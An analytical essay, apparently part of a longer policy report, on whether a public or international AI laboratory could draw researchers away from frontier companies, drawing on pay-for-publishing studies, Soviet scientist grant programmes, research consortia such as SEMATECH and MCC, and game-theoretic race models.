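Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared several job offers made to the same person to see whether scientists accept lower salaries for the freedom to publish. Comparing the salaries of different scientists can be misleading, because the best ones can demand both high pay and freedom, so the freedom can appear to cost nothing.

He surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral research at leading universities and medical centres, and collected 166 offers from 66 people who had received more than one. Their ability was the same whichever offer they accepted. The calculation has the form

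ln(salary) = a + b × P

where *a* is a separate constant for each biologist, and *P* is 1 if the job allows publication and 0 if it does not. Stern estimated *b* at −0.27, so an offer that allowed publication paid about 24 per cent less than an offer to the same person that forbade it. When he ignored who had received each offer, *b* was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This discount combines two opposing effects. Scientists enjoy publishing and will accept less money to do it. But a company whose staff publish may also learn of other people's discoveries sooner, and it can share the resulting profit with those staff as higher pay. The biologists may therefore have valued publishing at more than the 24 per cent Stern observed.

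The estimate is often cited, but the evidence for it is limited. More than nine-tenths of the offers allowed publication, and only 123 offers had usable salary data, so the result depends on at most about a dozen offers that forbade it. When Stern excluded university jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. The salaries offered also averaged little more than $60,000. A biologist who gave up a quarter of that lost about $15,000 a year, whereas an AI researcher earning $1.94 million would lose $485,000 by giving up the same share.

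Scientists differ greatly in how much they value being able to publish. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering how they would trade publishing against pay. Almost no salary would persuade some of them to give up publishing. But among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, over a third would give it up for no extra pay.

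A laboratory that offers freedom to publish may struggle to attract people from secretive companies. Researchers who care little about publishing lose least by joining such a company, so its staff probably include many of them. The offer should work better on doctoral students who have yet to choose an employer. However, survey answers don't commit students to anything, and those who say they would refuse to give up publishing may reconsider when they see the salary.

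Sauermann and Roach also found that students who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, put a higher price on being allowed to publish. But these students cost more to hire even when the job allowed publishing. A public laboratory that lets researchers publish could therefore get a larger discount from the strongest candidates and still have to pay them more than others.

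A discount of 25 per cent would cut the extra cost of the cheaper plan for 300 researchers from $28 million to $10 million a year. The laboratory would offer each of them about $183,000, three-quarters of the $244,500 they could earn in industry. At the 99th percentile, the extra cost would still be about $319 million a year, down from $464 million. A Geneva institute offered Hanneke, the engineer in San Francisco, a third of her salary, which is a discount of 67 per cent. To accept, she would have to care about publishing far more than Stern's biologists did, or want something else as well.

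### Compute and colleagues

A shared project would find it harder to offer compute in place of salary, because companies offer plenty of both. Stern found something similar with laboratory equipment. Across all the job offers he studied, those with cutting-edge equipment paid more, though the connection disappeared when he excluded university jobs. Either way, the biologists did not have to accept lower pay to get good equipment. A large computer at a public laboratory would remove one reason to refuse its offer, but would not by itself give a researcher a reason to leave a company that has a larger one.

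Governments plan to give EFAI 100 million hours of chip time a year. Shared equally among the 300 researchers, that would give each about 38 chips running nonstop, worth $1 million a year at $3 an hour per chip. Anthropic was spending at least $3.4 million a year per employee on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, although much of that went to serving customers. The public laboratory might be nearly as good for someone who runs many small experiments, but a researcher who trains the largest models would need most of her colleagues' shares for a single run.

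Public compute is more attractive when it allows work that companies avoid. Researchers at Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre used public compute to build Apertus, a language model that anyone can download. They also released its training data and development records. A scientist studying how a model acquired a fault can therefore do more with Apertus than with a model whose maker hides the data. But most of the builders already worked for public institutions, so Apertus is stronger evidence that public compute can make academic jobs more interesting than that it can draw people out of companies.

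Akcigit and colleagues suggest that providing public compute may matter as much as traditional research subsidies. That seems plausible, given how many young researchers moved to large companies after 2017, but their data don't include researchers' access to chips. The present schemes can't test the claim either, because EFAI has yet to open and researchers can use the Swiss machines without changing employers.

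Scientists do seem willing to accept lower pay to work with good colleagues. Stern asked the biologists to rank their job offers by pay and by the quality of the research environment. An offer ranked one place higher for research quality tended to rank about a third of a place lower for pay. Only 16 of 53 biologists ranked their best-paid offer first for the freedom to choose their own projects. Because these are rankings, a laboratory can't use them to work out how many dollars a brilliant colleague is worth.

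A new laboratory has no existing staff to attract candidates. Each candidate may want to come only if the others do, so none may come. Companies get around this by hiring groups. In 2013 Google bought a start-up that had grown out of Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto, and hired Hinton and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Researchers might be more willing to join a public laboratory if the people they work with best were coming too, so it could make offers to a whole team that take effect only if most members accept.

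### Purpose, security and residence

Some researchers will give up money for work they think is right. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited on this basis, and in Sauermann and Roach's survey, the wish to contribute to society was one factor that raised the price students put on publishing. But companies can appeal to the same wish. Many people join Anthropic because they think they can make AI safer there, and a public laboratory would have to convince them that they could do more good outside the company.

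A public institution can more easily promise job security, provided its own funding lasts. That security could become more valuable if AI threatens engineers' jobs. Sanders and Schneier write that technology firms are betting on AI to replace many entry-level and even mid-level engineers. A permanent contract would appeal most to the engineers who fear being replaced, but companies would miss them least, so job security might help staff a laboratory without taking anyone important out of the race.

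A government can also offer the right to live in its country, which no company can grant. In the Census data, only 45 per cent of AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021 were born in the United States, while 19 per cent were born in China and 10 per cent in India. Many of the immigrants have since become citizens, but others depend on temporary visas.

For an Indian engineer on an H-1B visa, permanent residence in Switzerland, with a work permit for her spouse, might be worth a considerable pay cut. It would cost the Swiss government very little. A Dutch engineer can already work in Switzerland, so the offer would mean much less to her. The offer also has to cover the family from the start, because if an engineer's husband must wait two years for permission to work, the couple loses his income as well as part of hers.

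### Refusing to bid for stars

In a February 2026 essay in *Nature*, Sanders and Schneier argue that universities should stop trying to match company salaries. They argue that companies pay so much for individual stars because they believe in the "10x engineer", who supposedly achieves ten times as much as a colleague. Schneier, a security expert, posted part of the essay on his blog the next month as *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*.

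Sanders and Schneier point out that teams do most scientific work. A study of papers from 1900 to 2011 found that those by larger teams had more impact, even after accounting for self-citation. Nobel laureates have also published with increasingly large teams. Sanders and Schneier would therefore spend money on institutions that outlast any one member. They would raise the pay of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, limit raises for famous professors, and promote academics who advise governments or maintain free software.

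One proposal is for universities to offer intellectual freedom and work for the public good. Its main example is Apertus, partly because the Apertus builders did not try to compete with frontier companies. The proposal cites evidence that industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 per cent lower, which is close to Stern's figure.

Much of this is sensible advice for a university. The $250 million in Meta's offer would pay 1,000 postdoctoral researchers $62,500 a year for four years, and some of them would probably do excellent work. But the evidence about teams supports the argument less than it seems to. Large teams may have more impact because able scientists attract collaborators and money, and a team's success does not prove that it could have succeeded without its best member. Google DeepMind, one of the successful institutions that Sanders and Schneier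 praise, also belongs to a company that pays very well.

The plan also has a different aim from a project meant to slow a race. More equal pay might persuade a doctoral student to stay at a university, but it gives a highly paid engineer less reason to leave a company. A laboratory that needs a few such engineers may have to pay them well, even if it adopts the rest of the plan.

A researcher's intellectual freedom depends on the security of the institution that promises it. Sanders and Schneier note that American universities have lost a great deal of federal funding and face threats of investigation. Researchers who fear political interference might prefer a treaty organisation, which no single government can easily punish.

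### Western money for Soviet scientists

The closest precedent for paying scientists to stay out of dangerous work began after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Russian state funding for science fell by 75 per cent in three years. Nuclear physicists went on hunger strike and looked for work as tram operators. *From Crisis to Transition*, a study based on discussions with nuclear physicists, recounts that in 1996 the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre killed himself after being unable to pay his staff for more than five months.

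Western governments feared that former Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. It paid the scientists to do civilian research, and most stayed at their institutes. The National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center* puts its spending on projects at more than $860 million, with about 74,000 participants, or about $11,600 each over the life of the programme.

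Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, examined whether Western grants made Russian scientists less willing to work for rogue states. They surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12 per cent among scientists who had received Western grants and 25 per cent among the others, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball.

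Western grants may have gone to better scientists, who had less need to emigrate to North Korea. If so, Russian grants, which scientists also had to compete for, should have reduced willingness to go too. Ball and Gerber reported in a conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, that they did not. The Western grants may have been more effective because they were larger, or because they brought contact with foreign colleagues. They may also have attracted people who already sympathised with the West.

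The survey has two other weaknesses. The American programme that supported the ISTC paid for the survey to evaluate its own work, and respondents may have guessed which answer would please a Western sponsor. The sample also largely missed the people Western governments feared most. The journal's summary calls the respondents weapons scientists, but Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, and Gerber and Ball (2008), in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, confirm that the sample left out the Soviet military-industrial complex. The respondents who had done weapons-related research were neither more nor less willing to go than the rest.

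Scientists who would consider a job in Pyongyang may not take one. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets by then, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. The grants may have prevented some sales, but most scientists who gave up weapons work seem to have found other ways to earn a living at home.

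### The $500 grants

The financier George Soros ran a much simpler programme for scientists in basic research. In 1993 his foundation gave more than 26,000 people $500 each, about a year's salary. The only scientific requirement was at least three articles in approved journals since 1988. This simple rule allowed the foundation to pay out within four months of announcing the grants.

It also allowed Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, to measure the grants' effect. She compared scientists whose third most recent article had appeared in 1988, which qualified them, with similar scientists whose third most recent had appeared in 1987. Which side of the cutoff a scientist fell on was largely luck. Qualifying raised the chance of receiving a grant by only 15 percentage points, since many who qualified did not get one, so Ganguli divided the difference between the two groups by 0.15 to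 estimate what a grant did for someone who received it.

Scientists who just missed the cutoff published 3.5 papers between 1994 and 2002, and a grant led to about 4.8 more. It also raised the chance that a scientist was still publishing between 1998 and 2002 from 50 to 90 per cent. These are very large effects for $500. Dividing by 0.15 makes any accidental difference between the groups almost seven times larger, so the true effects may well have been smaller. A simpler comparison, of everyone just above the cutoff with everyone just below it, gave a 20 per cent increase in papers per year.

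The grants kept many people in science outside Moscow, where scientists had few alternatives, but had no such effect in Moscow, which had more private jobs and more foreign funding. They did reduce emigration from Moscow by 32 percentage points among scientists who continued to publish, perhaps because people there had a better chance of leaving.

A second grant seems to have made team leaders more likely to emigrate. It gave $1,000 to the research teams of applicants whose three best articles had appeared in the journals with the highest impact factors, a measure of how often scientists cite a journal's articles. The team leaders also published more, and Ganguli suggests that the money kept them productive until they could find a job abroad. The same could happen at a public AI laboratory, where publishing good papers would help a young engineer get a better offer from a company.

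### Lessons for an AI laboratory

American programmes for weapons scientists often paid people who posed little risk. The US Energy Department said one programme had supported more than 16,770 scientists and created 2,790 lasting jobs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, examined 97 projects with about 6,450 participants. More than half had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction, and 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. At one institute, the department had counted 350 new jobs, but managers could account for only 160, most part-time.

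Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, which was a reasonable use from their point of view. The director of a public AI laboratory would be similarly tempted to hire good academics who were easy to recruit, so its sponsors should ask what other offers each person had.

Part-time funding also left scientists free to keep working on weapons. GAO's 2001 report *Nuclear Nonproliferation* found that most scientists paid under an American programme still worked on Russian weapons of mass destruction and drew a state salary as well. According to the National Academies, auditors had raised a similar concern about the ISTC in 1995, because its projects did not necessarily take up all of a scientist's time. Joint posts at a public AI laboratory would have the same weakness, so the laboratory has to pay for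 all of an engineer's time if the purpose is to take her out of the race.

The two cases differ most in what scientists could earn elsewhere. Soros could offer a scientist a year's salary for $500, whereas paying 300 AI researchers at the 99th percentile in industry for a year would cost $582 million, or $1.94 million each, even at 2021 rates. Their employers are also eager to keep them. San Francisco today is more like Moscow in 1993 than like the poorer cities where the grants kept people in science, and AI researchers there have far better alternatives than scientists in Moscow ever did.

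Public institutions would have their best opportunity if a large AI company failed or laid off many of its researchers. For a few months, capable people might accept salaries they would normally refuse. A public laboratory would need money in reserve and a hiring rule almost as simple as Soros's. If it took a year to approve appointments, other companies would hire the best candidates first.

Public computing centres could also use Ganguli's method to test whether access to compute keeps people in public research. When a centre has more good applications than chip time, it could score them and follow the researchers just above and just below the cutoff for five years. If the successful applicants were less likely to join companies, governments could estimate how much chip time it took to keep each additional researcher.

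## What persuades firms and governments to take part

Even if Hanneke, the engineer in San Francisco, wanted to accept a public laboratory's offer, her firm could refuse to hold her job open. The Chinese government can also refuse to let a DeepSeek researcher travel. A shared project therefore has to offer something to employers and governments too, and they will compare it with what they could get by staying in the race.

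### Two games

Suppose Hanneke's firm and its closest competitor can each lend their best engineers to a joint project or keep them working on their own models. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to her firm and the second is its value to the competitor.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Competitor lends engineers | Competitor keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| **Her firm lends engineers** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
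| **Her firm keeps them** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hanneke's firm does better by keeping its engineers, whatever the competitor does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the competitor shares its engineers, and 2 instead of 0 if the competitor keeps them. The same is true for the competitor, so both firms keep their engineers and get 2, when they could have had 3 by sharing them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the same numbers in their argument about states, and change three of them to reach a stag hunt. One change is enough. If joint work becomes worth 5 to each side instead of 3, and everything else stays as it was, the game looks like this:

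| Stag hunt | Competitor lends engineers | Competitor keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| **Her firm lends engineers** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Her firm keeps them** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hanneke's firm now does best by doing whatever the competitor does, so it has to judge how likely the competitor is to cooperate. If that probability is *p*, lending is worth 5*p* and keeping is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so lending is better when *p* is above two-thirds. In the first game, keeping was better whatever the value of *p*.

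Nobody has measured the real payoffs. A firm that expects the first AGI to be worth trillions of dollars might replace the 4 in the tables with 100, and then no joint project could plausibly compete. A firm that expects a lead of a few months and a price war might replace the 4 with a 3.

### Five factors and five tools

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, which a company can do while competing hard on everything else. Lending engineers to a shared project is a bigger sacrifice, but the same factors apply. The table below matches each factor to a tool that a shared project could use and shows how the numbers in the stag hunt change.

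| Factor | Change in the stag hunt | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Inspection, so that each side can check what the other is doing |
| Large shared gains | 5 becomes 6 | Cost sharing, which gives each member more research for its money |
| Low exposure if others defect | 0 becomes 1 | Secondment, which lets a firm call its engineers back |
| Low gain from defecting | 4 becomes 3 | Access to results for contributors only |
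| Large shared losses if everyone defects | 2 becomes 1 | Exemption from competition law, so that firms can agree on penalties for cutting corners |

With these numbers, any one of the four payoff changes lowers the confidence Hanneke's firm needs from two-thirds to a half. Two or three together would lower it further. The last match in the table is the loosest, because a regulator's fines or a court's damages could make racing costly without any agreement among the firms.

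Askell and colleagues point out that trust and suspicion can both reinforce themselves, since a company that visibly trusts another tends to earn trust in return, and one that shows suspicion invites it. Repeated dealings help because anyone who cheats can expect retaliation later. But if AI progress became so fast that a single lead decided the outcome, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter cheating. A close race also makes cheating more tempting, and the leading American companies are only months apart.

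All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, which doesn't test whether companies behave as the theory predicts. The closest thing to a test is the record of research consortia, in which competing firms paid for joint work and sent people to do it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason logically and understand ordinary language. Eight competing manufacturers, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, lent researchers to a new institute in Tokyo, usually for a few years. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, wanted people under 35. That probably suited the companies too, because they could send promising juniors and keep the senior engineers who ran their profitable product lines.

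The companies were sceptical, and the ministry paid for almost all of the project, about $400 million over the decade. That lowered the companies' risk but gave them little reason to care whether the research succeeded. The institute built working parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, and a programming language to run on them, but by then cheap general-purpose machines had taken over the market. The ministry gave the software away, and the manufacturers made little commercial use of it. They did get back researchers with several years' experience of parallel computing.

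### MCC, the American reply

Ten American computer and semiconductor companies conceived the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982 because they feared losing to Japan. Each paid a one-off fee of $500,000 for shares in it, according to Texas Monthly. Members also paid for individual research programmes, and in return could use the results three years before anyone else. When its president, retired admiral Bobby Ray Inman, gave the interview *Cooperation is key*, MCC had thirteen members and aimed for American dominance in supercomputers.

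Some companies were afraid of losing trade secrets. Inman conceded that some had "undoubtedly" offered financial incentives to their best researchers, presumably to keep them from going to MCC. This is to be expected when members share the results equally, because a company can keep its best engineer at home and still get the same results as one that sends its best. Inman responded by turning down weak nominees and recruiting heavily from outside the member companies. Hiring outsiders would solve the staffing problem for a shared AI project, but it would take nobody away from the member firms.

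In theory, a consortium can be a better place to do research than a company's own laboratory. When a dozen companies own it jointly, each has less reason to interfere in a project, because the others would get most of the benefit. Researchers then have more freedom, and more capable people may want to join. But by 1986 MCC's members were impatient, and some of its researchers felt pressure to hand over useful technology faster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inman to Leave Joint High-Tech Research Effort*.

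MCC also restricted what its researchers could tell outsiders and even one another. The journalist John Lannan, who visited four years after it was founded, attributed this partly to the management style of Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, and partly to the owners' belief that secrecy helped them against foreign competitors. A researcher who wanted to publish would have gained little by moving there.

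Low exposure also had a drawback, because companies that had risked little found it easy to leave. The computer company NCR knew almost nothing about superconductors when it paid $100,000 to become a founding member of MCC's programme on them. A little more than a year later, NCR and five other original members had pulled out, The Scientist reported. MCC's best-known project, Cyc, an attempt to give computers common sense by writing down facts one at a time, became a separate company in 1994. MCC closed in the early 2000s without achieving the dominance its founders wanted.

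### SEMATECH

SEMATECH, a consortium to improve computer chip manufacturing, had more lasting support from its members. Fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed it in 1987–88, after Japanese producers had taken much of the world market. The US Defense Department paid about half of the consortium's annual budget of roughly $200 million.

Each member of Sematech, the US semiconductor consortium, contributed 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales a year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). The largest companies therefore paid $15 million a year for access to a programme worth about thirteen times as much. Because of the minimum, a company with sales of $20 million would have had to pay 5 per cent of them.

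About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on secondment from member companies, working at its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. In a survey by Congress's audit office, several executives said that the technology spread most easily through personal contact and that sending people to Austin had been useful. An employer can thus have a selfish reason to lend engineers, who come back having learned from the other members. This helps with recruitment but is a problem for anyone hoping to slow a race, because the engineers return to their firms better at their jobs.

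The sources do not establish whether members held back their best people, but smaller companies stayed out partly to keep theirs. Executives at firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or do without their best engineers for a year or more. Lending twenty good people would hardly affect a large company but might take all the good people a start-up has. An AI consortium on the same terms would suit Google much better than a new laboratory with one outstanding team.

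SEMATECH tested manufacturing equipment, helped suppliers improve it, and set standards for connecting machines. About 80 per cent of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Members could share this work because they made their money from chips, which SEMATECH did not design or sell. The closest equivalents in AI would be data-centre security, tools for testing models, and perhaps the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic both need. A joint frontier model would be more like Intel and its competitors designing a processor together.

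Members also got earlier access to the results. At first, suppliers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Outsiders and suppliers objected so strongly that SEMATECH dropped the rule in late 1991, though members could still get new equipment six to nine months early. A similar rule for AI safety research would make membership more attractive, but it would be harder to defend than one for research that only saves money, because every non-member would be running less safe systems in the meantime.

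SEMATECH required members to give two years' notice before leaving, which protected the others from a sudden withdrawal. LSI Logic and Micron announced their departure in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had shifted from developing advanced manufacturing processes to funding equipment makers. An AI company would be reluctant to commit to a two-year notice period because several generations of models can appear in that time.

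### What SEMATECH did to research spending

Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH led its members to spend more or less on research. Spending should rise if SEMATECH committed members to work that benefits the whole industry and that each would otherwise leave to the others, but fall if it mainly saved them from repeating one another's experiments.

One study used the accounts of 71 American companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's 14 original members, to compare research spending as a share of sales in members and non-members. It controlled for the year, the company's age, its usual spending and its spending the year before. Membership appeared to lower the share by 1 to 1.8 percentage points. If the typical reduction was 1.4 points, members would have saved about $300 million a year on their 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, equal to 9 per cent of the industry's research spending.

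Irwin and Klenow interpret the 9 per cent fall in research spending to mean that the members learned as much as before for less money, not that chip research slowed. AI companies that saved money this way could spend it on more chips for their own models, and the race would go on at least as fast.

The estimate is also shaky. Members' research spending rose after 1988, from 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales. The estimated fall is relative to non-members, whose spending rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent, which may have had other causes. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 current and past members about the effect on their spending. Only five replied, three reporting no effect and two a reduction.

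In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the results. One effect was published as a reduction of 1.04 percentage points, but they found about a hundredth of a point. When they added more companies and five more years, most estimates still pointed towards lower spending, but they varied widely. Flamm and Wang conclude that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research spending "somewhat", but they don't have much faith in the method.

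Flamm and Wang also show how sharing could make companies spend more. Suppose two firms each need to complete preliminary work costing $90 million before spending $30 million on a product that earns $100 million. Alone, each would lose $20 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each pays $75 million in all and makes $25 million, so both go ahead. (Flamm and Wang give the argument without figures.) A shared AI project that paid for the dull, expensive groundwork of training could bring new competitors into the race in the same way.

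The best evidence that members valued SEMATECH is that the companies that stayed kept paying after government funding ended in 1996, at levels above their earlier private contributions. This also suggests that they might not have needed the subsidy by then, although Flamm and Wang argue that public money can be justified even when firms gain from sharing.

### Competition law

Competing companies that plan their work together may break laws against collusion. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which is a prisoner's dilemma for the companies but good for their customers. A race that makes products dangerous is bad for customers too, but an agreement to end it can look much like an agreement to raise prices.

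The US National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave registered research consortia a partial exemption from antitrust law. Courts must weigh a consortium's benefits against its harm to competition, and a plaintiff who wins against a registered one can recover only actual damages, not triple damages. An AI consortium for testing models would fit this law fairly easily. A promise by several companies to delay their next models would be harder to defend, because it restricts what they sell and is not research.

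Secondment raises another legal problem. A firm would be more willing to lend a researcher if the other members promised not to hire her. But in 2010 the US Justice Department made six technology companies, including Apple and Google, end agreements not to approach one another's employees about jobs. A narrow promise covering only people on secondment might be lawful if the project could not work without it. Companies would want to know whether it was lawful before they sent anyone, and a government that wanted them to take part could easily settle the question.

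### What governments wanted

Governments supported all three consortia for national advantage. Japanese research consortia of the late 1970s helped inspire SEMATECH, and the Fifth Generation project provoked the creation of MCC. SEMATECH then became a model for new Japanese consortia in the mid-1990s. Each project brought domestic rivals together and gave the other country a reason to do the same. A bloc laboratory for AI could easily have the same effect on China.

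The Defense Department paid for half of SEMATECH after a panel of its advisers warned in 1987 that the decline of American chipmakers might threaten national security. Only American-owned firms could join, and in 1988 the consortium turned away a Japanese company with American operations. Sources disagree on whether the company was Hitachi (Irwin and Klenow) or NEC (Flamm and Wang).

SEMATECH later opened up to foreign companies, deciding in 1995 to work with them on equipment for larger silicon wafers. A few years later, five of its 13 members were foreign. By then American producers had recovered and the government was withdrawing its money. This is an encouraging precedent for a bloc laboratory that might one day admit outsiders, but SEMATECH's new members came from Europe, South Korea and Taiwan, all on friendly terms with Washington. Sharing manufacturing equipment with them was also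 much less sensitive than sharing a frontier model with China would be.

A joint project between rival governments would need to change their incentives by other means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want enforcement as well as verification, so that breaking a promise brings a penalty. They mention severe economic sanctions as one possibility but admit there are few concrete proposals strong enough for a technology that might decide who dominates the world.

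Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider a plan in which governments deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. They remain undecided about deterrence and prefer cooperation. In the stag hunt, the threat would lower the payoff of 4 that a state gets by racing alone. But sabotage might fail against a well-defended data centre, leaving missiles as the only threat, and a government might attack because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model.

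An international laboratory could ease some of these fears. A government that seconded researchers to the laboratory would know what was being trained there and would have less reason to attack it. Those researchers would not be able to detect a secret project somewhere else, so governments would still need ways to check one another's data centres.

### Commitments by today's AI companies

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it, as Askell and colleagues recount. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

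If competitors believed this promise, it would do a lot to slow a race. The leader could spend more time on safety without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. OpenAI's researchers would also move into joint work with their employer, as in Brundage's plan. But OpenAI decides which projects count as safety-conscious and how close they are. It was still competing with Anthropic and Google in December 2026, when the companies were so close that each could claim the others should be helping it. Competition authorities might also object if one leading AI company stopped competing with another in order to help it.

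The Frontier Model Forum requires far less. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members compare safety practices, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models and about threats. The forum has also helped run a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. This work is useful and places little burden on members, which is probably why competitors have been willing to join. Members' researchers can contribute without leaving their own firms' projects.

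Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary, but *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

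Outside auditors could raise trust by giving each company some evidence of how the others behave. Experience in other industries suggests that much depends on the government. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's own inspection body with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the chemical industry. Experts generally consider the nuclear body more successful, perhaps because a federal regulator oversees it and can punish offenders. The Accord would be closer to the nuclear example if the White House made it binding, with real penalties.

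The Accord may make it harder to staff a shared project. In early December the White House said that the six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. The companies and the auditors will all want experienced safety researchers, and METR already cannot find enough of them.

Of the three commitments, only OpenAI's charter promise would move a company's staff into joint work, and OpenAI has not acted on it. The Accord's signatories could add a promise to lend engineers, though each company would still choose whom to send. SEMATECH's 14 original members lent an average of 16 people each. At that rate, the six signatories would supply fewer than 100, about as many as the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute.

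## Whether losing researchers would slow a race

Even if a shared project drew 100 engineers from the leading firms and kept them permanently, the race might not slow much, and it could become more dangerous. Much depends on which firms the engineers came from.

### A race that a reckless team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

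A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Researchers matter in this model because they add to a team's capability, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) defines as how quickly a firm could build the AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions.

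AI companies can learn a lot about one another from the systems they release, so the version of the model in which every team knows every team's capability is probably closest to the present race. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the second team has 0.7, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team would have to set its own 0.2 lower to win. Its expected payoff would then be *s* − 0.2, the probability that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.5 × *s*. The two are equal when *s* is 0.4. If the leader took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by undercutting it, so the leader settles at 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

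In general, the leader's safety level is the gap between the top two teams divided by enmity, capped at 1. The table applies this rule to different movements of researchers, assuming every other team has a capability of 0.5 or less.

| What happens | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The leader loses researchers worth 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
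| The second team loses researchers worth 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Both lose researchers worth 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both lose researchers worth 0.1, and enmity halves | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

The researchers a public laboratory most wants probably work for the leading company. In the model, recruiting them would make the race more dangerous, unless the laboratory took so many that the company fell far behind. Recruiting equally from both teams would have no effect. However, the model doesn't account for time, so it leaves out any benefit from reaching the dangerous stage later.

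The number of teams matters most clearly when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each team then chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team could have. A high μ means that skill counts for more than taking risks. With μ at 1 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for four teams, 60 per cent for five and 67 per cent for six. A shared project that absorbed an entire company would therefore reduce the danger, whereas one that took a few people from each of five companies would still leave five teams racing. A bloc laboratory that entered the race would increase the danger.

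Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. For the same five teams, the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 72 per cent if each team learns its own capability, and to 67 per cent if every team learns all the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. This result depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, whereas real companies can adjust theirs when they see what a competitor does.

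### How much output a firm loses

If a firm's research output equals researchers^0.4 × compute^0.6, losing a tenth of its researchers would reduce output to 0.9^0.4, or about 96 per cent, of its previous level. This calculation assumes that all researchers are equally good, that the firm replaces none of those who leave, and that its compute stays the same.

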